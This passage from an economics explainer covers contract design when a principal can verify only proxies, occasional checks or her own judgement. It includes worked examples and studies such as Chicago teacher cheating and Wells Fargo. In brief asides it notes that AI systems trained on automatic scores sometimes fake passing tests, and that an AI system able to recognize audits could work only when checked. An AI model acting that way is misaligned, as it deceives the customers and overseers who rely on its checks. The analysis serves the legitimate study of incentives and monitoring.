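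Erlei also let human sellers delegate their decisions to a model and choose its instructions. When human customers could see the instructions, the markets became highly efficient even without liability. Erlei suggests that outside the laboratory, some regulation may be necessary before customers can believe what a seller discloses about a model's instructions.

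## Paying for a measure that stands in for success

A principal who cannot prove that a task succeeded can often prove something closely related. A software company might struggle to show a court that a program does what its customers need, but it can show that the program passed automated tests. Economists call such a measure a *proxy*. Exam scores are a proxy for what pupils have learned, and the number of accounts a bank opens is one for how well it serves its customers.

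### Honest mistakes

Suppose that nobody can verify success in the running example, but a court can see whether the work passed a check. Good work passes with probability t and bad work with probability f. An agent who works produces good work 80% of the time, so he passes with probability 0.8t + 0.2f. If he shirks, he passes with probability 0.3t + 0.7f. Working raises his chance of passing by 0.5(t − f) and costs him 10, so the bonus for passing must be at least

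10 / [0.5(t − f)] = 20/(t − f).

If t is 0.9 and f is 0.4, the bonus is 40. An agent who works passes 80% of the time, so the expected payment is 32 and the principal keeps 48. This is less than the 64 she keeps when a court can verify success, but more than the 30 she gets from an unpaid agent who shirks. As t and f get closer, the required bonus grows without limit. If they are equal, no bonus can motivate the agent to work, because working does not raise the chance of passing.

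Passing bad work is a more expensive mistake than failing good work.

| Check | t | f | Bonus | Expected payment | Principal keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 1 | 0 | 20 | 16 | 64 |
| Half of good work fails | 0.5 | 0 | 40 | 16 | 64 |
| Half of bad work passes | 1 | 0.5 | 40 | 36 | 44 |
| Both kinds of mistake | 0.9 | 0.4 | 40 | 32 | 48 |

If half of all good work fails the test, the agent gets twice the bonus half as often, which makes no difference to him if he is risk neutral. A risk-averse agent would want compensation for the added risk. But when bad work passes, the principal pays bonuses for failures, and an agent who shirks collects some of them. In this example, the bonus is worth paying only if f is less than about 63% of t.

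### When the agent can fake success

So far the mistakes have been accidental. Now suppose the agent can also write a program that passes the tests without doing what the customer needs, as AI systems trained on automatic scores sometimes do.

| Action | Cost to the agent | Probability of success | Probability of passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 10 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Shirk | 0 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Fake | 2 | 0.3 | 0.9 |

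With a bonus of b, the agent expects 0.8b − 10 from working and 0.9b − 2 from faking. Faking is better for him at every bonus because it costs less and passes more often. At a bonus of 40, he expects 22 from working and 34 from faking, so he fakes. The principal then pays an average of 36 for work worth 30. She would do better to pay nothing, but the pass rate in her records is 90%, higher than if he had worked.

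She cannot solve this by paying for a failed check as well. She would have to pay at least 80 more for failing than for passing to make the agent prefer work to faking, but at least 40 more for passing than for failing to make him prefer work to shirking. Grossman and Hart's procedure therefore discards work as an action she can induce. An agent who fakes five times in seven and shirks otherwise passes exactly as often as one who works, at an average cost of about 1.4. If working and shirking were his only choices, the informativeness principle would make the check valuable, because it is still evidence of which he did.

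Faking might do no harm if it passed the check less often. At a 60% pass rate, a bonus of 40 would still be enough, because the agent would expect 22 from either faking or working. At 70%, the bonus would have to rise to 80 and the expected payment to 64. The principal would keep only 16, so she would give up on the check.

Some agents wait to see the result before deciding whether to fake a success. Suppose the record of success is accurate unless the agent spends 15 to make a failure look like a success. If the bonus is 20, he will do this after every failure and keep 5. A success is then worth only 15 more to him than a failure, and he won't work unless the difference is at least 20. Raising the bonus doesn't help, because it increases his payoff equally after a success and after a failure. With such a measure, a success can never be worth more to the agent than a failure by more than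 the cost of faking one.

Lauzier (2021), in *Ex-post moral hazard and manipulation-proof contracts*, asks whether a principal should try to prevent all fraud that inflates reported results. In his model, a financier funds an entrepreneur who can work hard to raise profits and can later borrow money secretly to make them look higher. If every borrowed dollar costs the same, the best contract gives the entrepreneur no reason to inflate profits. For each true result, the financier can pay him what he would have kept after inflating it. This leaves his incentives unchanged and avoids the cost of the fraud.

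This doesn't always work if the cost per dollar rises with the size of the loan. The new contract may make a large deception unprofitable but a smaller, cheaper one worthwhile. Lauzier finds that the best contract then sometimes allows fraud, because a large bonus gets enough extra effort from the entrepreneur to make up for the occasional waste.

### When only one of two tasks is measurable

An agent can also raise a proxy by doing real work of the wrong kind. Critics of bonuses based on test scores fear that teachers will drill pupils in basic skills and neglect curiosity and creative thinking. Holmström and Milgrom (1991) modeled this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*.

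A teacher puts effort e₁ into skills that a test measures and e₂ into skills that it does not. His effort costs him C(e₁, e₂) and is worth B(e₁, e₂) to the principal. The test result is e₁ plus random noise with variance σ². The principal pays him a fixed salary plus α times the test result. B₁ and C₁ are the marginal benefit and marginal cost of effort on the tested skills, and C₁₂ is the rate at which that effort raises the marginal cost of effort on the untested skills.

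1. The teacher increases his effort on the tested skills until C₁ = α. Nobody pays him for the others, so there he stops at C₂ = 0. (The model assumes that he enjoys some teaching for its own sake.)
2. If he then does one more unit of tested teaching, he must change the untested kind by −C₁₂/C₂₂ to keep C₂ at zero.
3. The extra unit is therefore worth B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂ to the principal. At the best α, this equals its cost to the teacher plus the cost of the extra risk he bears.

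The result is

α = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²[C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂]),

where r is his risk aversion, as in the earlier model with a single task. If the tasks do not affect each other, C₁₂ is zero and the formula is the same as for one task. If they compete for his time, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus is smaller. If they help each other, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger, because rewarding the tested skills also improves the others.

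For example, suppose the teacher's cost is ½e₁² + ½e₂² + ½e₁e₂ − 15(e₁ + e₂), where e₁ and e₂ are weekly hours of tested and untested teaching. On a flat salary, the teacher spends 10 hours on each. A bonus of 3 per tested hour raises tested teaching to 14 hours and lowers untested teaching to 8. If the test is perfectly accurate, the best bonus is B₁ − ½B₂, where B₁ and B₂ are the values to the principal of a tested and an untested hour. If both are worth 3, the best bonus is 1.5. If a tested hour is worth 3 and an untested hour 6, the best bonus is zero, even though the principal can measure tested teaching exactly and the teacher responds strongly to money.

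The case for a fixed wage is even stronger when the agent cares only about his total hours. Any bonus for one task then makes him abandon the other. Holmström and Milgrom consider a builder remodeling a house, whose client can measure whether he finishes on time but not his courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without these, the best contract pays a fixed wage, even if the builder is risk neutral. He is willing to work a certain number of hours without a bonus and doesn't mind how he divides them, so he follows the client's wishes.

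This conclusion holds only if the agent is willing to do some work without a bonus. But in the running example, he shirks completely when paid a fixed wage.

A principal can sometimes avoid the conflict by splitting the job. If one teacher covers basic skills and another creative thinking, the principal can reward the first for test scores without distracting the second. She can also limit what else the agent does. Holmström and Milgrom cite studies of electronics companies by Erin Anderson and David Schmittlein, who found that the difficulty of measuring an individual's sales was the best predictor of whether a company employed its own sales staff or used independent agents. Holmström adds that the independent agents earned only commissions and could sell other companies' products, while the employees earned fixed wages and could not. This fits the theory, though the companies chose these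 arrangements themselves and may have had other reasons.

### Accurate measures of the wrong thing

The best bonus can be zero even without noise. *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker 1992) showed more generally that pay based on something other than the principal's objective will not usually lead to the first best, even if the agent is risk neutral. How well such pay works depends on how the measure is related to the objective, and in particular on whether the same actions raise both.

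In an example from Holmström, the principal values only the agent's real work, e₁, but the measure is e₁ + e₂, where e₂ is manipulation. The two activities cost the agent ½e₁² + ½e₂². If the agent gets a share α of the measure, he puts α into each activity. The principal gains α and the agent's costs are α², so their combined surplus is α − α². At a share of 1, the agent does the efficient amount of real work, but the cost of manipulation cancels the net gain from that work. The best share is ½, which gives a surplus of ¼, compared with ½ in the first best, where the agent does the efficient amount of real work and no manipulation.

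With such costs, if the true value is p₁e₁ + p₂e₂ and the measure is g₁e₁ + g₂e₂, the best bonus achieves this fraction of the first best:

(p₁g₁ + p₂g₂)² / [(p₁² + p₂²)(g₁² + g₂²)].

The fraction is 1 if the measure weights the two activities in the same proportions as the principal does. Multiplying the whole measure by ten would change nothing, because she could divide the bonus by ten.

A measure can follow the true value closely for years and still be a poor basis for pay. A seaside café's revenue and profit both rise in good weather and fall in bad, so they may look almost interchangeable in the accounts. But a manager who earns a share of revenue can raise it by selling meals below cost, which lowers profit. The owner could not have seen this in the old accounts, because the manager had no reason to do it before she paid him for revenue.

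### Evidence from Kenya

*Teacher Incentives* (Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer, 2010) studied an experiment in western Kenya, where teachers missed about a fifth of school days. A Dutch charity chose 50 of 100 schools at random and offered their teachers prizes for good results in the district exams. The prizes, which included suits and tea sets, were worth 21% to 43% of a typical month's salary. The scoring formula gave a very low mark to anyone who missed the exam, to stop schools from pushing weak pupils out.

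By the second year, the schools in the program scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on this formula than the others. About two thirds of the improvement came from persuading more pupils to sit the exam, and the rest from better marks. Participation rose by 7 percentage points, but the dropout rate didn't change. Pupils scored about 0.14 standard deviations higher on the district exams. On a separate exam that did not count toward the prizes, the difference was close to zero.

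The teachers were no more likely to be at school, but they held more exam preparation sessions. Their pupils improved more on multiple-choice questions than on those that required a written answer. Three quarters of the teachers said they had assigned more homework because of the program, but their pupils' reports showed no increase. The gain on the formula disappeared when the program ended.

The estimates are imprecise, and the difference between the gains on the two exams is not statistically significant. Glewwe and colleagues also found no decline in the outcomes that the prizes did not reward, so the teachers seem to have added exam preparation without neglecting anything the researchers measured, a milder result than the critics feared. In a similar experiment in India, pupils also improved in subjects that earned their teachers no bonus and on unfamiliar questions designed to test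 understanding. Teacher attendance didn't improve there either.

### Cheating in Chicago and false accounts at Wells Fargo

Some teachers went beyond exam preparation and cheated. Jacob and Levitt (2003), in *Rotten Apples*, examined pupils' answers to individual questions in Chicago's public schools from 1993 to 2000. They looked for classes whose scores jumped one year and then stagnated or fell the next, and for suspicious answers, such as the same string of correct answers from many pupils in a weak class. The two signs were largely unrelated in most classes, but they occurred together far more often than expected among the classes with the most suspicious answers. From this excess, Jacob and Levitt estimated that a teacher or administrator had cheated in at least 4% to 5% of classes each year.

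They tested their method in 2002, when the school system retested more than 100 classes a few weeks after the regular exam and kept teachers away from the answer sheets.

| Classes | Reading gain on the regular exam | Reading gain on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cheating | 28.8 | 12.6 |
| Large gains but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 |
| All Chicago classes | 14.3 | No general retest |

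The suspected cheaters lost all their unusual gains, while the apparently good teachers kept theirs. The suspected cheaters would have ranked higher on the regular scores alone.

In 1996 Chicago began putting schools on probation if too few pupils read at the national standard, and it soon stopped promoting pupils who failed to reach minimum scores. In weak classes, the two reforms raised the rate of cheating on a given test by 0.43 and 0.65 percentage points respectively, from an average of only 1.1%. Teachers received no bonus under either reform, and the city had not yet closed and restaffed any elementary school on probation.

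Holmström gives a similar example from Wells Fargo, which rewarded branch managers for selling existing customers more products. These sales had been growing and were very profitable, so the measure seems to have worked for some time. But as the bank raised its targets and measured performance daily, some managers began to open accounts without their customers' knowledge. These accounts earned the bank only about $2.6 million. By the time Holmström spoke in December 2016, the bank had paid $185 million in penalties, thousands of employees had lost their jobs or resigned, and the chief executive had left. Holmström thought the damage to the bank's reputation had cost it far more than the penalties.

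Scandals cannot show how often such bonuses go wrong, because bonuses that work rarely make the news. The Chicago study is better evidence because it covers a whole school system. It suggests that most teachers did not cheat in this way, although its method misses many moderate cases.

### When a proxy works

The number of windshields Safelite's installers fitted was only a proxy for good work, but it worked well because the installers had to redo bad installations without pay. Holmström and Milgrom note that manufacturers who pay piece rates often also monitor quality carefully.

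A narrower measure can also work if it captures what the principal most needs. Glewwe and colleagues mention a successful program in India that paid teachers for attendance and used monitors from outside the school. Attendance does not guarantee good teaching, but if the monitor is honest, a teacher has to come to school to be marked present. The Kenyan prizes depended on scores that teachers could raise without coming to school more often.

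The measure also has to be hard to fake. In the running example, a bonus of 40 could make the agent work only if a fake that passes 90% of the time would cost him at least 14. Larger bonuses would require the fake to cost even more, so a principal whose check is easy to fool cannot make up for this by paying more. In Chicago, cheating was about 50% more common when teachers gave the exam to their own pupils, and 65% less common in classes that combined two grades, where a cheating teacher would have needed two sets of answers. Jacob and Levitt concluded that proper supervision could prevent much of this cheating at relatively low cost.

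Supervising the exam does not stop teachers from spending too much time preparing for it. To prevent that, the principal has to measure the neglected tasks as well, give them to someone else, or offer a smaller bonus. If she can find out the true result in only some cases, she can also base pay on those cases instead of the proxy.

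## Paying for success that is checked only sometimes

A software company that doesn't trust its automated tests could hire an expert to check whether a program does what customers need, but experts are expensive, so it would not want to do this for every program. Suppose that in the running example, the principal can buy an error-free check of whether the task succeeded, and that a court will accept the result. She checks a fraction p of all jobs, and the agent cannot tell in advance which ones.

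### Two ways to pay

She could pay a bonus b for every claim of success unless a check refutes it. The agent will then claim a success after every job, because a false claim costs him nothing and may go unchecked. He gets the bonus after every success and after a fraction 1 − p of failures, so a success is worth pb more to him than a failure. Work raises the chance of success by 0.5 and costs 10, so the bonus must satisfy 0.5pb ≥ 10, or b ≥ 20/p. The expected payment is

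(20/p) × [0.8 + 0.2(1 − p)] = 20/p − 4.

Alternatively, she could pay only for successes she has checked. A success is still worth pb more than a failure, so the bonus must still be 20/p. But she now pays it with probability 0.8p, so the expected payment is 16 however rarely she checks.

| Share of jobs checked | Bonus | Expected payment if she pays unrefuted claims | Expected payment if she pays only checked successes |
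|---|---|---|---|
| All | 20 | 16 | 16 |
| Half | 40 | 36 | 16 |
| One in five | 100 | 96 | 16 |
| One in ten | 200 | 196 | 16 |

Paying every claim that isn't refuted is expensive because the agent gets the bonus for every unchecked job, whether or not he worked. Even if checks were free, the principal would have to check more than 37% of jobs to do better than the 30 she expects from an unpaid agent. If a check costs 20 or less, she does best by checking every job.

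If the principal pays only for checked successes, she should check as rarely as she can. When a check costs 20, checking every job leaves her with 44, and checking one in five leaves her with 60. The largest bonus she can pay limits how rarely she can check. If it is 100, she must check at least a fifth of all jobs. Without a cap on the bonus there is no best contract, because checking less often and paying a larger bonus is always slightly better, as in Mirrlees's example of rare and severe punishments.

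A risk-averse agent values rare bonuses less, so the principal's expected payment rises when she checks less often. Take the agent from the earlier example, who values a payment s at √s. If the principal checks every job, the cheapest contract costs her 29 on average. If she checks half of them, the cheapest contract pays 100 for a checked success, 4 for an unchecked job and nothing for a checked failure, and the expected payment rises to 42. If she checks one in five, the expected payment is about 101, which is more than a success is worth to her.

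### Crime and bankruptcy

Economists first studied this trade-off in law enforcement. Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, asked how much a society should spend on catching offenders and how severely it should punish them. A one-in-two chance of a fine of 200 and a one-in-twenty chance of a fine of 2,000 both cost an offender 100 on average. If he is risk neutral, the two penalties deter him equally, but the second requires far fewer police. The cheapest policy is then to bring the chance of conviction close to zero and raise the fine to match.

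The argument is even stronger if offenders dislike risk, whereas risk aversion made rare checks more expensive for the principal. This is because rare fines threaten only people who break the law, while rare bonuses make pay uncertain for people who work. Becker did not recommend the extreme policy for every crime. He cited studies of seven serious crimes in the United States, which found that the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the severity of the punishment. In his model, this means that offenders like risk, so the best chance of conviction is well above zero.

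If limited liability did not rule out fines, the principal in the running example could use the same idea. She could check one claim of success in ten, fine the agent 180 if she found it false, and pay him 20 for every other claim. After a failure, a false claim would bring him 20 nine times in ten and cost him 180 one time in ten, so on average he would gain nothing by making it. An honest agent would never pay the fine, as long as the checks made no mistakes.

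In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, Townsend (1979) applied the idea of costly checks to loans and insurance. In one version, a firm raises money from an outside investor, and only the firm sees what its project earns unless someone pays for an audit. Without an audit, the firm must pay a fixed sum, because if the payment depended on its report, it would report whichever earnings let it pay least. The firm will ask for an audit only if it then pays less in total, including the cost of the audit.

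Townsend showed that, if audits are not random, the best contract requires an audit only when earnings fall below a certain level. This resembles a debt, since the firm either pays what it owes or declares bankruptcy and opens its books. In Innes's model, described earlier, debt was best because it motivated effort. Earnings in Townsend's model do not depend on effort, and debt is best because it saves on audits.

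Random audits can be cheaper still, which Townsend acknowledged as a major criticism of his result. Suppose the firm earns either 50 or 150 and owes 80. If it earns 50, it hands over everything. If it earns 150 and pays its debt, it keeps 70. If it earns 150 but reports 50, it keeps 100 if nobody audits it and nothing if somebody does. Auditing 30% of the low reports is then enough to make a risk-neutral firm honest, because lying would also leave it with an average of 70.

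The best policy may also reward people who pass a check. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh, 2026) studies a principal who cannot use payments. If she can fully commit to a policy, she inspects agents of intermediate efficiency at random and rewards those whose reports prove true.

### Why the principal may not carry out her checks

All these schemes rely on the principal checking as often as she promised. But if she pays only for checked successes, every check costs her money and may require her to pay a bonus. Once the agent has finished, the principal would rather not check at all, and an agent who foresees this will shirk.

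Paying unrefuted claims gives her a reason to check, because she may save a bonus. But this reason disappears if she is sure that the agent has worked and that work always succeeds. Suppose work costs 10 and always produces a success worth 100, while shirking never does. The principal pays 20 unless a check, which costs her 5, reveals a failure. If the agent always worked, she would never check. If she never checked, he would always shirk, and she would then want to check every job. In equilibrium, both must be unpredictable:

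1. The agent must be indifferent between working and shirking. Working leaves him with 20 − 10 = 10, and shirking leaves him with 20(1 − q), where q is the chance of a check. So q is one half.
2. The principal must be indifferent between checking and not checking. A check costs 5 and saves her 20 if the agent shirked, so he must shirk one time in four.

She expects 75 from his work and pays 20, which leaves her with 55. If she could commit to checking half of all jobs, he would always work, and she would keep 100 − 20 − 2.5 = 77.5. Changing the payment hardly helps. A larger payment reduces shirking because she saves more when she catches him, but she also pays it more often than not.

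Khalil (1997), in *Auditing Without Commitment*, found a similar problem when the agent privately knows his production costs. The contract must give the agent a reason to comply and the principal a reason to audit. The principal audits more often than she would if she could commit to an audit policy in advance.

If honest work sometimes fails, the principal does not have to accept shirking. In the running example, a fifth of all claims are false even when the agent always works, so with a bonus of 25, a check saves the principal 5 on average. If a check also costs 5, she is willing to check 80% of claims, which is just enough to make him work.

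The principal can also let someone else decide when to check. Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, considers a government that cannot commit to a tax audit policy. If it puts a manager in charge of audits and pays him according to publicly observable totals, it can do as well as if it could commit to a policy. It cannot achieve this by keeping control of the audits and committing to the same totals.

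Another solution is to make unchecked work expensive for the principal. Garbuz, Procaccia and colleagues show in *Clause for Concern* that a principal who can commit only to payments can still give herself a reason to check. In the example where work always succeeds, she could promise the agent 10 after a passed check, nothing after a failed one and, oddly, a higher payment of 15 for unchecked work. Checking good work then costs her 15, made up of 5 for the check and 10 for the agent, which is the same as leaving it unchecked. She is therefore willing to check every job, the agent works, and she keeps 85.

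### Inspecting the agent's actions

Checks can also reveal what the agent did. In *Contracts with Inspections*, Ezra, Leonardi and Russo (2024) assume that everyone sees whether the task succeeded, and that the principal can pay to inspect the agent's actions as well. If she were allowed to pay the agent only when she inspects, she could again inspect very rarely and spend almost nothing on inspections. They therefore let her withhold the success payment only if she catches the agent deviating from the agreed actions.

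In the running example, an agent who works gets a success payment t with probability 0.8. If the principal inspects a fraction p of jobs, an agent who shirks gets it with probability 0.3(1 − p). The smallest payment that induces work is 10/(0.5 + 0.3p). Suppose an inspection costs 5. The principal keeps 64 if she never inspects, 65 if she always does, and about 65.2 if she inspects two jobs in three. The gain is small here because inspections can save her at most the agent's rent of 6. With n possible actions, the ratio of her earnings under random inspections to her earnings under fixed ones can grow in proportion to n.

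When there are many actions, the principal must decide which to look for. A fast algorithm can find the best fixed set to inspect if inspecting more actions never costs less. For random inspections, Ezra and colleagues found a fast algorithm for submodular costs, which monitoring software might have if each further activity costs less to track. If the cost of inspecting a set is instead the highest of its totals on several price lists, finding the best random scheme takes exponentially many queries.

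### Paying for a second opinion

A principal often gets some evidence for free and can then decide whether to buy more. Garbuz and colleagues give the example of a customer who buys computer code. She can find out at almost no cost whether it compiles, and then decide whether to pay an expert to read it. Her contract must specify which first results will lead her to hire the expert, and what she will pay the seller after each result.

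Once the principal has chosen which first results will trigger an inspection, a linear program gives the best payments. Choosing those results is harder, because the number of options doubles with each possible first result. In the hard cases, the agent can do the job properly or take one of many shortcuts. The first result is random and gives no evidence of what he did, and only an inspection after one of two particular results could expose a given shortcut. For each shortcut, the principal must inspect after at least one of its two results, or the agent will take a shortcut she has missed, but she wants to inspect after as few results as possible. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

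Saig, Garbuz and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation*, strengthened this result. They proved that no fast algorithm can guarantee any fixed fraction of the best profit, unless P equals NP. But they also describe two kinds of case that are easy to solve:

- If the agent has only a few actions, the principal needs to inspect only a few first results. As in ordinary contracts, she needs fewer positive payments than there are actions, and she has no reason to inspect a result if she will pay nothing whatever she finds.
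- If the two evaluations are independent and better results are always stronger evidence of costlier effort, she can induce the costliest action with at most two positive payments. One rewards a first result that she leaves unchecked, and the other rewards a second result.

Random second opinions, like rare checks of success, leave the principal with no best contract if she can commit to any probability and any payment, because she can make the cost of inspections as small as she likes. A best contract does exist if she cannot commit to the probabilities, or if an inspection can never raise the agent's pay. In one example from Garbuz and colleagues, always inspecting a certain first result costs the principal 6.6 in total. Inspecting it at random costs 6.375 if inspections cannot raise pay and 6.315 if she cannot commit to the probabilities, so she saves less than 5% either way.

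Saig and colleagues also used data on AI models to calculate contracts for a customer who cannot see whether a provider has used a cheaper model. In one case, the provider could use any of three OpenAI models to answer questions from a benchmark called AlpacaEval. The customer could see for free whether an answer was longer than 250 characters, and could pay people to compare it with a reference answer. Under the best contract, the customer paid $0.03 for a long answer without further checks. The customer had people judge the short answers and paid $0.47 for each one they preferred to the reference. The customer kept $1.00 per answer on average, 14% more than with the best contract that did not adapt to the first result.

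The second case used SWE-Bench, a collection of real software bugs. The customer ran two tests and then decided whether to run eight more. When tests were cheap, the best contract called for the extra eight after the code had passed both of the first two. When tests cost more, it called for them only after the code had failed both, and when tests cost more still, it never called for them.

These were calculations from benchmark results, and no provider signed such a contract. They also assumed that the provider could choose only which model to use. A real provider could shorten or lengthen its answers to suit the contract, so answer length might soon become poor evidence of quality.

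### What a check has to establish

The principal can check less often, but the checks she makes must provide evidence of success or effort. Suppose the expert passes 90% of good work and 40% of bad work, like the faulty check in the previous section. If the principal pays only for jobs that she has checked and the expert has passed, the bonus must be 40/p and the expected payment is 32, twice as much as with a perfect check. If the bonus is capped at 100, she must check two jobs in five instead of one in five.

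The checks must also be unpredictable, or the agent will work only on the jobs he expects to be checked. Auditors of an AI system's output face this problem if the system can recognize an audit. A principal who can never establish the truth, even for a sample of jobs, needs other evidence, such as a comparison of different workers' reports.

Finally, a court must be able to confirm what a check found. Otherwise, the principal could avoid paying the bonus by reporting a failure every time.

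## Bonuses that rest on the principal's own judgement

A manager can tell whether an analyst's report was useful but could not easily prove it to a court. Economists call such a judgement a *subjective evaluation*. A bonus based on such an evaluation will not motivate the agent if the principal can save money by denying a success, so she has to make that lie unprofitable.

### Giving up the money either way

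In 2003, MacLeod proposed a contract in which the agent does not always receive what the principal pays. In the running example, the principal pays 20 in every case. The money goes to the agent if she reports a success and to an outsider, such as a charity, if she reports a failure. Economists call paying the outsider *money burning*, because the money is lost to both parties. The principal saves nothing by lying, so she may as well tell the truth. The agent again gains 20 from a success, which is just enough to make him work.

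The principal expects 80 − 20 = 60, compared with 64 when a court can verify success. The difference of 4 is the average amount that goes to charity, because one job in five fails even when the agent works. Incentives improve, as with the outsider in Holmström's partnership, because the parties sometimes give up part of what they have produced.

Money burning also changes which results the principal should reward. Suppose she can tell excellent work from good work, and that both count as successes.

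| Her evaluation | Probability if he works | Probability if he shirks |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| Good | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.70 |

If a court could verify the evaluation, the principal would pay only for excellent work, because it is the strongest evidence of effort. The bonus would be 10/(0.30 − 0.05) = 40, and the expected payment would be 12. But if only she knows the evaluation, she has to give up 40 whatever she reports. Paying 20 for either good or excellent work is then cheaper, because she gives up only 20.

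Pay is more compressed when it rests on the principal's own judgement than when results are verifiable. Lang finds that if the agent is risk-averse, the best contract pays the same for every evaluation except the worst. The highest payment determines what the principal gives up in every case, and she gains nothing by withholding money from the agent, so she does it only after the evaluation that points most strongly to shirking. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs 2005) cites evidence that managers are reluctant to rate their employees, especially when the ratings affect pay.

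### Letting the agent object

The principal never ends up burning money if the agent can see the result too. The contract can pay him according to her report alone, but make her burn 20 if she reports a failure and he calls it a success. His pay doesn't depend on what he says, so he has no reason to lie. She gains nothing by denying a success, and after a real failure they agree, so she keeps the full 64. If the agent recognizes a success only half the time and otherwise has no opinion, the penalty must be 40, because he would catch only half of her lies.

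MacLeod and Tan call this arrangement an authority contract. The principal speaks first, and the agent's information is used only to punish her if she is dishonest. MacLeod had argued in 2003 that the agent's pay should never depend on his own report, but Chen, Chen and Ho (2016), in *Optimal Contracting with Subjective Evaluation Revisited*, found that MacLeod's proof was invalid. The claim is true if each party can observe only a good or a bad signal and the agent's signal adds no information to the principal's. They found a counterexample with three possible signals.

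A practical weakness is that the agent has no reason to tell the truth either. After a failure, an agent with a grudge could claim a success, which would cost the principal 20 and the agent nothing.

### Why people rarely burn money

Bester and Münster (2013), in *Subjective Evaluation versus Public Information*, found it hard to think of real contracts that require payments to outsiders. Their example, taken from Fuchs, is that some baseball teams fine their players and give the money to charity.

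One reason may be Watson's objection that the two parties would rather share the money than give it away. If they split the 20 equally, a reported failure costs the principal 10 and a reported success costs her 20. She would then always report a failure, and the agent would get 10 whether or not he had worked. Lang's lottery, described earlier, avoids this problem if the draw immediately follows the report, because whoever gains from the draw will refuse to renegotiate.

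The principal can also make a bad report costly to herself by dismissing the agent. Bester and Münster assume that if she dismisses him before he has finished, she loses a fraction α of what he would have produced. In the running example, falsely reporting a failure saves her 20 but costs her 100α, so she tells the truth if α is at least one fifth. Dismissing him after a real failure costs her nothing, so she keeps 64. If α is only one tenth, she must also burn 10 after each reported failure, and she keeps 62. Dismissal is a cheaper way to keep her honest than burning money, because it costs her most when she is lying, whereas burning 10 costs her the same whether or not the agent succeeded.

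A verifiable but inaccurate record can also help. Suppose a public record shows the wrong result one time in ten. If the principal paid for recorded successes, she would keep 61.5. She could instead pay 20 when she herself reports a success, and burn 22.2 when she reports a failure and the record later shows a success. A false report of failure would then cost her 0.9 × 22.2 ≈ 20 on average, as much as the bonus it would save, so she has no reason to make one. After a real failure, the record wrongly shows a success, and she burns the money, only one time in ten. She keeps about 63.6, although the agent's pay never depends on the record.

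### A prize that somebody must win

A principal with several agents can avoid burning money by making them compete. *Past and Future Developments in the Economics of Relational Contracts* (Fahn, MacLeod and Muehlheusser, 2023) credits the economist James Malcomson with showing in 1984 that a firm has no reason to misrepresent its workers' performance if it must pay them a fixed total. A court only has to check that the firm has paid that total.

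Suppose the principal hires two agents like the one in the running example and promises a prize to whichever does better, tossing a coin if both succeed or both fail. If both work, each wins half the time. If one shirks, he wins outright with probability 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. They tie with probability 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.38, and he wins half of those ties, so his chance of winning is 0.25. Working therefore adds 0.25 to his chance of winning and costs him 10, so the prize must be 40.

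The principal spends 20 per agent and keeps 60 from each, the same as with money burning. But now the agents receive all the money, so each expects 20 − 10 = 10, compared with 6 under the earlier contract.

With more agents, she can do even better. Suppose she hires a thousand and must give a bonus of 20 to exactly 80% of them. If they all work, close to 80% will succeed, so the bonuses go to almost everyone who succeeds and almost nobody else. She pays 16 per agent and keeps about 64. Zabojnik (2011), in *Subjective Evaluations with Performance Feedback*, shows that such a forced distribution of ratings can provide fully efficient incentives in a very large workforce. In a small workforce, it is useful only if the firm's verifiable measure is poor.

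Contests create other problems, which the two-agent example can put in numbers:

- **Sabotage.** An agent who lowers his rival's chance of success by 0.1 raises his own chance of winning by 0.05, which is worth 2 to him. He will do it if it costs him less than that, although the principal loses 10.
- **Collusion.** If both agents shirk, each still wins half the time and expects 20 instead of 10. The principal would be left with 10 per agent. At a prize of exactly 40, neither gains by breaking such an agreement.
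- **Favoritism.** The principal pays 40 whoever wins, so nothing stops her from choosing a friend. If the agents think she will ignore their performance one time in five, the prize must rise to 50.

The principal could discourage sabotage and collusion by rewarding the agents for doing well together. But she would then owe more after good results than after bad ones, and would again be tempted to deny the good results.

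### Promises between people who will meet again

If both parties see the outcome, they could tell an arbitrator about it, but they may not need one if they expect to deal with each other again. They can rely instead on a *relational contract*, a promise that they keep because breaking it would end a valuable relationship.

In the running example, a principal who breaks her promise saves 20 now but loses 34 in every later round if the agent never trusts her again. Whether that deters her depends on how much she values the future. Let δ be her discount factor, meaning that 1 in the next round is worth δ to her today. The future losses are then worth 34δ/(1 − δ), so she pays if

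34δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 20, or δ ≥ 20/54 ≈ 0.37.

This requirement is modest. The discount factor also reflects the chance that the relationship will end for other reasons, so a patient principal would pay the bonus even if the chance of another round were only 50%.

If the agent could also be trusted to pay the principal something after a failure, an even lower discount factor would be enough. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Malcomson, 2010) explains that the required discount factor then depends on the parties' combined gain from continuing, however they divide it. In the example, they gain 70 − 30 = 40 a round together, so δ would need to be only one third. Limited liability rules out such payments.

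The calculation assumes that a broken promise ends all trust. The principal has less to lose by breaking a promise if the parties might agree to start again, since both would gain, or if she could easily find another agent who knew nothing of her past. And if everyone knows which round will be the last, standard theory predicts that she will never pay a bonus. She has no reason to pay in the last round, so the agent shirks in it. She then has nothing to lose by cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies back to the first.

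*Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) found that the best relational contracts often have a simple form. The terms can stay the same in every round because the parties can settle rewards and punishments immediately with money. When effort is hidden, pay has only two levels. The example with three evaluations suggests why. A principal who pays a bonus of 40 for excellent work alone keeps 68, but she can be trusted to pay the bonus only if δ is at least 40/78, or about 0.51. A less patient principal has to promise a smaller bonus for more results, such as 20 for either good or excellent work.

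A firm can also make a promise to all its workers together. In *Multilateral Contracting and the Employment Relationship*, Levin argues that such promises bind a firm more strongly and so improve motivation, but make it harder to adapt when conditions change.

### How formal measures affect informal promises

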